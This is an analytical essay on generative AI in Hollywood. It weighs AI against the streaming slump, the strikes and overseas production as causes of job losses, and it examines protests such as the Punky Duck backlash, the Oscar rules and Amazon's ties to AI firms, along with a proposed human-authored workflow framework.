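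The strikes, rather than AI, may explain why official figures show output per hour in film and sound recording rising by 21% in 2023. Studios could keep selling finished films while almost nobody was shooting new ones. Growth slowed to 6.7% in 2024.

### Fewer series, and more filming elsewhere

The end of the streaming boom is the most convincing explanation. Hall reports that the number of streaming series made nationally rose from 260 in 2019 to 539 in 2022, then fell to 414 in 2025. Streaming services had raced to make programmes that subscribers' fees didn't cover, and then cut their budgets.

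The strikes made matters worse for a while. Employment recovered by early 2024 to roughly its January 2023 level, then fell by another 36,000 jobs by November. That second fall came after the strikes had ended, so it was probably due more to studios ordering less than to the strikes.

Studios have also moved work abroad, where governments offer generous tax incentives. *Hollywood Spends More Than Half of Its Film Budgets Outside the US* (Fuster, 2026) describes an Ernst & Young study of films costing at least $5m. Between 1999 and 2024, the share of the major studios' film spending that went to films shot at least partly in America fell from 74% to 42%. The share of cast and crew working on such films fell from 72% to 43%, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink* (2026). The unions commissioned the study while lobbying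 for a federal tax incentive, so they had a reason to stress the losses. The shift took 25 years, so it can't by itself explain a sudden fall in jobs, but it left American crews with less other work when streaming services cut their orders.

Los Angeles has suffered more than most places. Local film production fell by 52% between 2019 and 2025, and the county study attributes over three-quarters of that fall to lost market share. New York City has also lost work, with film and sound-recording jobs falling by 20% between 2022 and 2025, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

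Mergers explain little of the loss so far. Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery puts about 2,495 jobs in Greater Los Angeles at risk, many of them corporate and technology jobs. Officials said this was not a forecast of layoffs, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *LA County report flags nearly 2,500 local jobs at risk*. Any cuts that follow the deal would also come too late to explain the jobs lost by 2025.

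AI doesn't easily explain the decline in reality television, because generated video is unlikely to have replaced shows about real people. Location filming for reality shows in Los Angeles fell 52% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, according to FilmLA's *Encouraging Signs for LA Area Filming*. The number of new unscripted series in America has fallen by a third since 2022.

### Studies that disagree about AI

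*Creative Disruption* (2026), a report from Otis College, an art school in Los Angeles, concludes that AI "is not responsible" for California's recent creative job losses. The state lost about 114,000 creative jobs between late 2022 and 2025. The researchers compared these losses with changes in the national economy and in the same industries elsewhere, and found that about half were specific to California. This method separates losses by place and industry, not by cause, so if AI had shrunk film-making everywhere, its effect would be in the half that California shared with other states.

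Their other test addresses AI more directly. They took the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, according to three separate measures, and found that employment in them had grown faster than in the economy as a whole. This is evidence against a general collapse in creative work. But the measures date from 2021 to 2024, one of them covers only language models, and the exposed occupations include software developers, so a sharp fall in employment among storyboard artists could easily go unnoticed.

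Otis College's account of AI use also quickly became outdated. It cited a January 2026 Netflix letter as evidence that the company used AI mainly for advertising and merchandising, but six months later Netflix reported using AI in about 300 titles. Even the survey data Otis College quotes show that more than 40% of film and sound-recording companies had recently used AI for some purpose, about twice the rate for all American businesses.

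Research on artists' pay is consistent with Otis College's conclusion. In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis uses Gallup surveys and federal data and finds little evidence so far that generative AI has broadly reduced artists' earnings. The finding covers artists of all kinds, most of whom don't work in film.

The economics writer Joseph Politano thinks AI has played a larger part in the job losses. *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026) reports that the US lost more than 200,000 creative jobs in four years, nearly half of them in film and sound recording. Every digital branch of the arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment grows, which Politano considers perhaps the clearest sign of AI's influence. But YouTube would produce much the same pattern, because it competes with television far more than with concerts. Politano admits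 that AI's effect is hard to separate from the effects of social media, mergers and work moving abroad. Two days later, Futurism reported the same figure under a far more confident headline, *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026).

### The jobs that AI should affect first

National totals miss many of the jobs that AI does best. The 36% fall doesn't include independent effects and post-production companies, which American statistics count separately. Many effects artists work outside America, partly because studios can collect tax credits by sending the work overseas, according to an article reprinted by Perkins Coie.

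Otis College interviewed more than 20 professionals in effects, animation, post-production, motion graphics and software in late 2025 and early 2026. None of them said that AI had replaced an entire role. But one video editor said, "We don't have a budget for an assistant editor anymore", and described being pointed to AI tools instead. AI either caused the loss of that junior job or was used to justify it. Otis College reported that such losses are not yet happening at scale, but expressed concern about where future editors will learn the trade.

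AI sometimes creates work. The owner of an effects company described a prominent television production where 15 artists were "fixing the AI", at a cost that wiped out the savings. These jobs may disappear if the models improve. Another editor hides their AI use for fear of seeming expendable, so employers may not yet know how many hours the tools save.

Storyboard and concept artists have good reason to worry, but nobody seems to have counted how many have lost work. Understanding AI reports that Vinny Dellay, a storyboard artist who has worked on Marvel films, hopes AI will let artists make "twice the boards in half the time". Artists would then make four times as many boards an hour, so productions would need fewer days of their time unless directors asked for four times as many boards.

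In animation, AI's clearest effect so far is pressure to work faster. A 3D animator told Otis College that AI creates unrealistic expectations of how fast artists can work. Matt Belloni has said that animation companies are already eliminating jobs. He may be right, but there is no count of lost jobs to support this.

The evidence on actors is just as thin. It isn't clear, for example, how many more extras Jon Erwin would have hired for *Moses* without AI. In October 2025 the investor Kevin O'Leary, promoting his acting debut in *Marty Supreme*, argued that AI extras could save productions millions of dollars. Official figures can't show whether other productions have replaced extras with AI, because they count the industry's 19,410 actors as a single group. This also hides any job losses among dubbing actors, for whom the public evidence is mostly individual cases, such as the AI-generated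 anime voices that Amazon withdrew.

### How the forecasts have fared

In January 2024 the consultancy CVL Economics published a forecast for the Animation Guild and other artists' groups, based on a survey of 300 entertainment executives. The consultancy estimated that AI would disrupt about 204,000 American entertainment jobs within three years. That period is almost over, but it is still impossible to say whether the forecast was right, because "disrupt" covered jobs that changed or merged as well as those that disappeared. Employment fell steeply, but mostly for reasons other than AI.

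Ben Affleck predicted in November 2024 that the effects business was "in trouble". Jim Geduldick, who supervised virtual production on *Here*, thought a film might no longer need 300 effects artists but would still need a dedicated team. *Bitcoin*, with its planned 55 AI artists, fits that prediction, though it is only one film. The talent agent Ryan Hayden expects "a massive cut" in the number of editors, but so far there is only scattered evidence of one.

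### Could cheaper films create more jobs?

Supporters of AI argue that lower costs will lead studios to make more films. Whether that helps workers depends on simple arithmetic:

jobs = number of productions × workers on each production

If AI cuts the average crew by 30%, the industry has to make 43% more productions to employ the same number of people (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43).

Some films support the argument. Miramax financed *Here* for $45m, and Geduldick said conventional effects would have made it too expensive. If so, AI created work for everyone on the film. But there is no sign of a general increase in work. Scripted productions shot in Los Angeles County fell from 228 in 2022 to 157 in 2024, according to TheWrap's *Scripted Los Angeles Film and TV Production Dropped 14% in 2024*. The county has gained market share only in films costing less than $20m, and that change began before the current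 tools existed. Hayden fears that as cheap films look better, expensive ones, which employ the most people at the highest wages, will become harder to make.

AI could also bring work back to Los Angeles by letting productions recreate distant places on a local stage, as *House of David* did when it moved some filming from Greece. In KYMA's *Production studio in Southern California embraces AI* (2026), a production company says that AI could be key to turning Hollywood around. Location filming in Los Angeles has not recovered yet. It fell from 36,792 shoot days in 2022 to 19,694 in 2025, The Washington Times (2026) reports. MyNewsLA's *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%* (2026) reports 4,171 shoot days in the third quarter of 2026, fewer than a year earlier, even though many more productions had California tax credits.

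But shoot days are a bad test of this claim because they count filming on location and leave out soundstages. A series that moved from Greece to an LED stage would not raise the count, and a local film that replaced its locations with AI would lower it. Payroll figures would capture both changes, but they would also include jobs that the tax credits had brought back.

The claim that AI creates new roles has better support, though mostly from people who sell AI. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) compared American job advertisements six months apart and found more openings for creative professionals and more explicit demands for AI skills. However, it counts advertisements rather than hires, and its main finding doesn't separate film from other creative work. Seven studios also had roughly 30 AI-related vacancies, but Los Angeles alone lost about 48,800 film and sound-recording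 jobs between 2022 and 2025.

Otis College (2026) estimates that the number of creative professionals in California grew by 2.1% in 2025, while support workers accounted for most of the job losses. That estimate is partly a statistical projection and includes designers and photographers outside film. If it is roughly right, the new jobs are going to different people from those who lost theirs. A caterer or driver who has lost work on film sets gains little from an opening for a job managing generative AI workflows.

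## Why have protests not slowed adoption?

Many people in Hollywood are angry about AI because they fear for their jobs. Their protests led a director to give up an AI series within days of its announcement and the Academy to rewrite its rules for the Oscars, but studios have kept adopting the technology.

It is hard to know whether studios would have adopted AI faster without the protests. Vanity Fair's *The Elephant in the Room* (December 2025) reported that many studios were restricting directors' use of generative AI while quietly hoping to lift the limits later and save a lot of money. Studios had legal reasons for caution, but they probably also feared a backlash. So the protests may well have delayed some uses of AI, even though they have not reversed the trend.

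### "Punky Duck"

In May 2026 Amazon approved three animated series under its GenAI Creators' Fund, which Amazon Web Services and Amazon MGM set up to encourage film-makers to use AI. One was *Punky Duck*, created by Jorge Gutierrez, the director of *The Book of Life*. He was a surprising choice. According to TheWrap's *Jorge Gutierrez Drops Out of Amazon’s GenAI Series After Backlash*, he had criticised generative AI on social media in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

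Gutierrez had watched AI spread through animation studios and wanted artists to have a say in how it was used, Paur reports in *Animator Jorge Gutiérrez Quickly Killed His Own Amazon Show After Death Threats*. He also hoped to get an original series approved quickly, according to Bleeding Cool's *Jorge R. Gutierrez Cutting Ties with Amazon/AI Animation Program*. Many critics saw the project as an endorsement of tools that threaten animators' jobs and exploit their work, Lang reports in *No Punky Duck*. Gutierrez made matters worse by comparing the technology to "having sex and then they hand you the baby", as quoted by Gizmodo, a comparison that leaves out the work animators are paid to do.

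Some of the criticism came from colleagues. According to a Kotaku headline, the director Guillermo del Toro spent a day writing posts that were apparently aimed at Gutierrez but didn't name him. Other people sent death threats to Gutierrez and his wife, and somebody published their home address. Gutierrez withdrew on a Friday morning, two days after Amazon announced the series.

In his statement that day, Gutierrez apologised to the people he had upset and did not mention the threats. He later told Variety that his intentions had been good but that he "was taking my family to hell". Criticism alone might have changed his mind, since he had told his critics on the Thursday that he was listening, but it is impossible to know. Because a threat can work without convincing anyone, this case is poor evidence that protest persuades people. The Substack commentator markspierce accepts in *Threats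 Silenced Punky Duck* that some of the critics' concerns were real, but says that a campaign of threats against a family "stops being criticism and starts becoming enforcement".

Amazon lost one series but kept the fund, and there is no report that it cancelled the other two, *Cupcake & Friends* and *Love, Diana Music Hunters*. Gutierrez predicts that studios will now make bad decisions about AI without artists, because artists who try to take part are "crucified". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his experience gives other directors a reason to avoid AI projects and studios a reason to announce less about them.

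### The Oscars, Cannes and Urbanworld

The Academy's changes came through an ordinary rules review, with no threats involved. On 1 May the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) set out three provisions on AI for films released this year:

- An acting role is eligible only if it appears in the film's legal billing and was "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent".
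- A screenplay must have a human author.
- The Academy may ask for more information about how a film used generative AI and what people contributed.

According to ArcaMax, the Academy had previously told voters to consider how far a human was "at the heart of the creative authorship", but had not required film-makers to disclose AI use. The Academy can now ask for this information, but still does not require it for every film.

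The rules clearly exclude Tilly Norwood. They would presumably also exclude the AI replica of Val Kilmer, regardless of what his estate agreed to, because he never acted the part. They are less clear about altered performances. ADM+S links the rules to controversies such as the modified Hungarian in *The Brutalist*, but Adrien Brody performed that role and could probably still win for it. Films with AI-generated crowds, palaces and rivers remain eligible, and voters decide whether people directed the creative work.

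Michigan Public's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026) reports that the Academy told NPR its rules had always evolved with technologies such as sound, colour and computer-generated imagery, and that AI was no different. This suggests that the Academy is not trying to keep AI out. The rules also change little for the studios, since none had cast a synthetic performer in a role likely to win an Oscar. They may still deter producers from casting one, because a serious dramatic part is worth less to a film if nobody can be nominated for it.

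Sources disagree about whether Cannes has restricted the use of generative AI. *Cannes Drew the Line on AI Films*, a post by the maker of an AI-assisted anime series, says that on 9 April the festival barred films from its main competition if generative AI drove the script, images or main performances. But the Associated Press, in a report from the festival in May carried by Newsday, said Cannes was issuing "no decrees banning AI" from its selections for now. The AP is the better source. The festival's own conditions, *Feature Films in Official Selection* (2026), also begin with ordinary matters, such as when a film was made and where it has already been shown.

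Thierry Frémaux, the director of the Cannes Film Festival, spoke strongly against AI just before this year's opening, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports. But the major Hollywood studios stayed away from the festival this year, so even a real ban would have had little immediate effect on them.

The WGA protested by ending its sponsorship of Urbanworld, a New York festival for film-makers of colour. Unlike the threats against Gutierrez, this was organised pressure that a union could defend in public. But it targeted a festival, which does not decide how studios make films.

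### Why it worked there

In these cases, opponents knew about the AI without having to investigate, and they knew whom to blame. But that was also true of *Young Washington*, Darren Aronofsky's *On This Day... 1776* and David Fincher's film about Cliff Booth. All three drew angry complaints, but audiences can still watch them.

Timing probably explains part of the difference. Gutierrez had barely begun *Punky Duck*, so he could cancel it at little cost. Fincher's critics were judging a trailer for a film that Netflix had already paid for. By the time viewers can see AI on the screen, the studio has spent most of the money, and withdrawing the film would cost it far more than a week of bad publicity.

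The effect of a protest also depends on whether its target needs the protesters' goodwill. Gutierrez had a reputation as an artists' champion, and the Academy's members include many of the actors and writers who feel threatened. Martin Scorsese, by contrast, can work without the Art Directors Guild's approval, and art directors are unlikely to turn down one of his films. The guild called his support for AI "a betrayal of the collaborative nature of cinema" in a statement quoted by TheWrap, but there is no report that he gave up his role at Black Forest Labs.

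### What the two sides believe

Christopher Nolan's comparison of AI to a Trojan Horse is mainly about the people promoting it. The Economist reports that he thinks their motives deserve scepticism. On this view, a tool can help a director and still leave film-makers dependent on companies with other priorities. OpenAI's closure of Sora, which left *Critterz* without its video model, is a small example of that risk.

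Kane Parsons and del Toro go further. Parsons would make AI disappear if he could, and del Toro told NPR in October 2025 that he would rather die than use generative AI. He compared technology executives to Victor Frankenstein, who creates something without considering the consequences. Promises of consent and payment can't fully answer this objection, because del Toro does not want to use AI even if it is lawful and fairly priced.

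Some organised campaigns want conditions on the use of AI rather than a ban. The Creators Coalition on AI, which the director Daniel Kwan, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and others launched in December 2025, wants consent and payment for creative work used by AI companies, and protection for jobs. It said at its launch that it was not rejecting AI altogether. A studio could adopt a great deal of AI and still meet these demands if it got consent, paid for the work and protected jobs.

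Supporters of AI in film usually argue that it is one more tool. Ted Sarandos of Netflix says that it takes great artists to make something great and that AI is not changing that. In *Hollywood's AI debate risks forgetting great stories still matter* (2026), Cary Woods, the producer of *Kids*, asks what AI could put on screen that film-makers couldn't before. He accepts that artists have legitimate worries about consent and pay, but points out that sound, digital cameras and computer graphics did not eliminate the need for creative vision. He cites Steven Soderbergh's John Lennon documentary as an example of AI serving a specific purpose in a project that a person directs.

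Woods is right about creative vision, but his history leaves out the workers. Sound films put thousands of cinema musicians out of work, although directors were still needed. The same omission weakens Sarandos's reassurance, because a great artist using AI may need fewer storyboard artists or set painters.

George Lucas thinks that resisting AI is as pointless as opposing cars once was. But cars were dangerous, and governments responded with driving tests, speed limits and seat belts. His comparison is therefore a good argument against trying to abolish AI, but also quite a good one for the rules that the guilds want.

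The two sides therefore disagree more about who will gain from AI, and whether anyone can enforce limits once studios depend on it, than about whether it can make a convincing river. Famous directors can't settle that disagreement through public statements.

### Contracts and a weak job market

Protests may not have slowed adoption because stopping AI was never their main aim. During the 2023 strikes, the guilds bargained over scripts, scans of actors and pay, and agreed to contracts that regulate AI without banning it. Snow (2026), in *Hollywood's AI war cools off*, describes the guilds' contract language as an attempt to contain the technology, and says resistance has since given way to cautious adoption.

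This fits well with the evidence on writing and acting, where the rules are strictest and the known uses of AI by studios are fewest. A studio that uses AI for a palace wall while keeping human actors is doing roughly what the actors' union agreed to, so the union would not see this as a failed protest.

But union contracts explain less about the uses of AI that have spread fastest. Many effects artists have no union contract, and the crews' agreement does little to stop software from replacing physical sets. Adoption went ahead in these areas mostly because workers had little power to refuse it, not because they accepted it in exchange for strong protections.

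The slump in employment could explain why workers had so little bargaining power. People who have been out of work for months are less likely to turn down a job because it involves AI, and a union whose members have used up their savings will find it harder to call a strike. The slump also gives creators a reason to accept offers like Amazon's. Gutierrez was attracted partly by a quick route to approval for an original series, since approval is hard to get when studios are ordering less.

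This explanation also has a problem, because jobs were already disappearing before the 2023 strikes, and the strikes happened anyway. But many people in 2023 may have expected work to recover quickly, and by 2026 they knew it hadn't. The slump probably made a second long strike less attractive, but the guilds' willingness to settle doesn't prove this, because they also won better contract terms.

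### Uses that nobody can see

Viewers can't object to a generated background that they don't notice. ADM+S says that public debate has focused almost entirely on what audiences can see, such as generated faces and synthetic voices. In *Hollywood shouldn't fear AI*, Albergotti (2026) argues that AI is already making effects cheaper and faster, even if executives don't like to say so. His claim that this will help artists make more films is a forecast, but his point about executives' reluctance matches what other insiders say about hidden use.

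Secrecy can't fully explain why protests have not slowed adoption, because Netflix told its investors about the 300 titles and the reaction did not stop the company. But its announcement left nearly all of those titles unnamed, and a campaign needs a film to boycott or a director to persuade. Netflix may not have intended to make protest harder, since investors mostly want totals anyway.

Even full disclosure might not change much for the most common uses of AI. Most Americans in YouGov's poll accept AI effects, so they would probably have little interest in learning that a film used AI to generate a sky or remove a microphone. Disclosure might matter more to the artists who would otherwise have painted the skies, and to their unions.

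### YouTube and the cost of making films

Studios can reply to their critics that refusing AI is also dangerous. Evan Shapiro calculates that people aged 13 to 54 spend more time on YouTube than on everything from five Hollywood companies combined. Jon Erwin hopes that AI will upend what he calls the "unsustainable economics" of Hollywood, where high costs push studios towards safe choices such as sequels.

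Shapiro's comparison makes Hollywood look weaker than it is. It leaves out Netflix, Amazon and Sony, which all belong to the studios' trade body, and people aged 55 or over, who watch a lot of television. It also measures hours rather than revenue, and someone who watches two hours of free videos and then buys a cinema ticket may be worth much more to a studio than to YouTube.

The calculation explains why executives want cheaper production, but not why they chose AI in particular. They could also make fewer films, pay stars less or film in cheaper countries, and they have done some of these things for years. YouTube was popular long before video generators worked, so competition from it cannot explain the timing by itself. Most likely, studios already wanted to cut costs and adopted AI when it became good enough to help.

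Competition from the millions of people making videos at home also weakens protest, because guilds cannot strike against them as they can against Disney or Netflix. If the guilds stopped the studios from using AI, these video-makers would go on using it. Kent Sanderson, the chief executive of the distributor Bleecker Street, told a panel at Cannes that in a couple of years people would probably be able to make something resembling a Marvel film in their basement, according to Newsday. That may be optimistic, but a studio executive who believes it will expect a ban on AI to help competitors, even if the executive sympathises with artists.

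### Technology companies with studios

Amazon makes films and also rents computing power to rival studios through Amazon Web Services. The Economist suggests that Amazon may be promoting AI partly because video models need a lot of computing power, and selling it could help pay for the company's data centres. Google may have a similar motive.

This gives Amazon a reason to encourage AI even when it saves no money on a particular film. If another studio spends $1m on Amazon's computing to make its effects, Amazon receives that $1m as revenue. The GenAI Creators' Fund can therefore provide Amazon with both programmes and a demonstration for customers. Amazon can still sell a great deal of computing if people make the decisions, as Albert Cheng, who runs Amazon MGM's AI studio, says they should. He told Axios that the use of AI "must be human-centered".

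Google DeepMind's investment of about $75m in A24 could make AI more respectable among directors than another deal with a technology company would, because A24 is known for films with a strong personal style. The investment is part of a research partnership, and there is no public evidence yet that the resulting tools have changed an A24 film. Parsons, who made *Backrooms* for A24, still wants AI gone, but his opposition did not prevent the investment.

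Amazon's handling of *Artificial*, a film about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made people in Hollywood more suspicious of studios' ties to AI companies. *Amazon’s Boss Explains Why the Sam Altman Movie Got Axed* (Strange, 2026) reports that Amazon MGM took on the project in 2024 and chose Luca Guadagnino to direct it around June 2025. About five months later, Amazon made a $38bn cloud deal with OpenAI, and in February 2026 it announced a $50bn investment in the company. In June it said it would not release the nearly finished film.

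Amazon told Gil (2026, *Amazon MGM Studios Backs Out of Sam Altman Biopic*) that the film would be "better served" by a different studio and that it was helping to find one. That statement doesn't explain why Amazon dropped the film. Cheng and Loving (2026, *Amazon MGM Dumps a Sam Altman Biopic*) thought Hollywood was bound to be suspicious. The order of events justifies the suspicion but does not prove that the investment caused the decision, since studios also drop films they expect to lose money on. The distributor Neon took the film, *Artificial*, within weeks, so if Amazon wanted to suppress it, it did not succeed.

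Ownership by a technology company is a persuasive explanation for Amazon's adoption of AI, but Disney and Lionsgate, which technology companies don't own, also made agreements with AI companies. Big technology firms have probably sped up adoption by supplying money and tools. They have probably also made it less sensitive to protest, because film is a small part of their business, and a boycott that would worry A24 would barely affect Amazon's finances.

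### Have famous film-makers changed sides?

Scorsese's endorsement made it easier for other directors to admit an interest in AI, and Axios reported in March that prominent creative people were softening their criticism. It cited Steven Spielberg, who said that he was against AI "if it replaces a creative individual" but saw value in it in many disciplines. Many opponents of AI could agree with that, and a studio might struggle to meet his condition that AI not replace creative people.

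Lucas and Soderbergh are not converts either. Lucas founded the effects company Industrial Light & Magic and promoted digital cameras, and Soderbergh has shot feature films on an iPhone. Gutierrez did change his position, but then had to change it back. The evidence for a general conversion is therefore weaker than the number of famous names suggests.

The timing also makes it unlikely that endorsements caused the growth. Netflix had bought InterPositive and was using AI on many productions before Scorsese's role became public in June 2026. His support may help studios defend decisions they had already made.

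Some people who work with AI agree with actors that films should not use synthetic performers. Loving's report on an October conference of film-makers who use AI quotes the suggestion that "we should unplug Tilly Norwood", a synthetic actor. By opposing synthetic actors, they can present their own work as a reasonable use of AI. Their position helps actors but does not protect set builders.

*Black Actors Said No. Antoine Fuqua Left. Paul Schrader Turned to AI* (Jack, 2026) reports that Schrader, who wrote *Taxi Driver*, plans to make a crime film with AI performers. He says that Black actors turned the film down because it had no positive Black characters, and that the director Antoine Fuqua later left it. Actors have been able to stop a film they found objectionable if enough of them refused to be in it. Synthetic performers could take away that power, which is a more serious threat to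 protest than any celebrity endorsement of AI. Schrader has only announced a plan, though. A film made under SAG-AFTRA's contract would face the union's rules on synthetic performers, and those performers could not win acting Oscars.

Digital cameras are a precedent. When Erwin started out in the 1990s, he used a $3,000 digital camera instead of a $300,000 35mm one, and established film-makers saw digital as a threat to the prestige of their craft. Nolan still shoots on film, but his refusal has not kept digital cameras off other people's sets. Individual directors may likewise keep AI out of their own films without stopping others from using it. Del Toro made *Frankenstein* for Netflix, which went on to use generative AI on about 300 other titles.

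### "Human Generative Workflows"

The most ambitious attempt at a compromise came from film-makers and technologists who had been meeting in private since November 2023, just after the strikes. Kathleen Kennedy, the former president of Lucasfilm, and Susan Ruskin, a dean at the American Film Institute, organised the talks, which began in the Los Angeles studio of the artist Refik Anadol. In August 2026 about 120 people attended a larger event at the institute, and The Ankler's *Hollywood’s Secret AI Talks Go Public. Here’s the Plan* published the group's first document. Jon Avnet, who co-chairs the Directors Guild's AI committee with Nolan, led a panel at the event.

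The document proposes sorting AI in finished footage into three categories:

| Category | Example | Who decides what appears | Copyright, in the group's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility techniques and embedded AI | Removing noise or cutting out a figure | The job usually has a correct answer | Generally yes |
| Human Generative Workflows | A model trained on a film's own paintings, with artists correcting the results | The artists | Yes |
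| Machine Generative | A performance made from a prompt | Mostly the software | Probably not |

In a Human Generative Workflow, artists might begin by painting pictures that set a film's look. They fine-tune a small model on these pictures, generate images with it, paint over the mistakes and retrain the model. Then they combine the results with conventional effects, choosing the camera position, lighting and composition themselves. The group wants productions to use the categories internally at first, and perhaps later in credits and guild paperwork.

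Its main example is *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, a six-minute animated film by Connie He. About 45 people worked on it, including veterans of Pixar and DreamWorks and researchers from Google DeepMind. Animators supplied rough movement for AI models to follow, and the models generated every frame that viewers see. The group argues that every frame is nevertheless entirely human-authored. Using 45 people to make six minutes of film doesn't look like a plan for cutting staff, though some of them were developing the tools during production.

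The framework would make arguments about AI clearer, since an actor negotiating over a synthetic double and an editor removing noise should not have to argue about the same word. But its copyright column is too confident, because the document quotes the Copyright Office's view that protection covers only human contributions.

The team in the example fine-tuned on its own art, but according to magpie.ae the film used Google's image generator Imagen, which had already been trained on a much larger collection. People are protesting about training data, licensing, consent and the effect on jobs, all of which the group deliberately leaves for separate discussions. A visual-effects artist could therefore lose a job to a production that fully follows a Human Generative Workflow.

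There has been little detailed public response. magpie.ae called the approach sensible but doubted that film-makers would get to decide, given the power of studios and technology companies. Ruskin says she is "not naive enough" to expect technology companies simply to follow Hollywood's lead, but thinks that refusing to take part would leave film-makers with no influence. Gutierrez gave much the same reason for joining Amazon's fund. Most of the people in Ruskin's meetings have preferred not to be named.

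The Ankler describes the document as an argument that is not yet an industry standard. The group suggests starting with actors' consent to machine-generated performances, because people are closest to agreeing on that issue. SAG-AFTRA's contract and the Academy's rules also already give the most protection there, so this first step would do little for the animators who were angry about *Punky Duck*.
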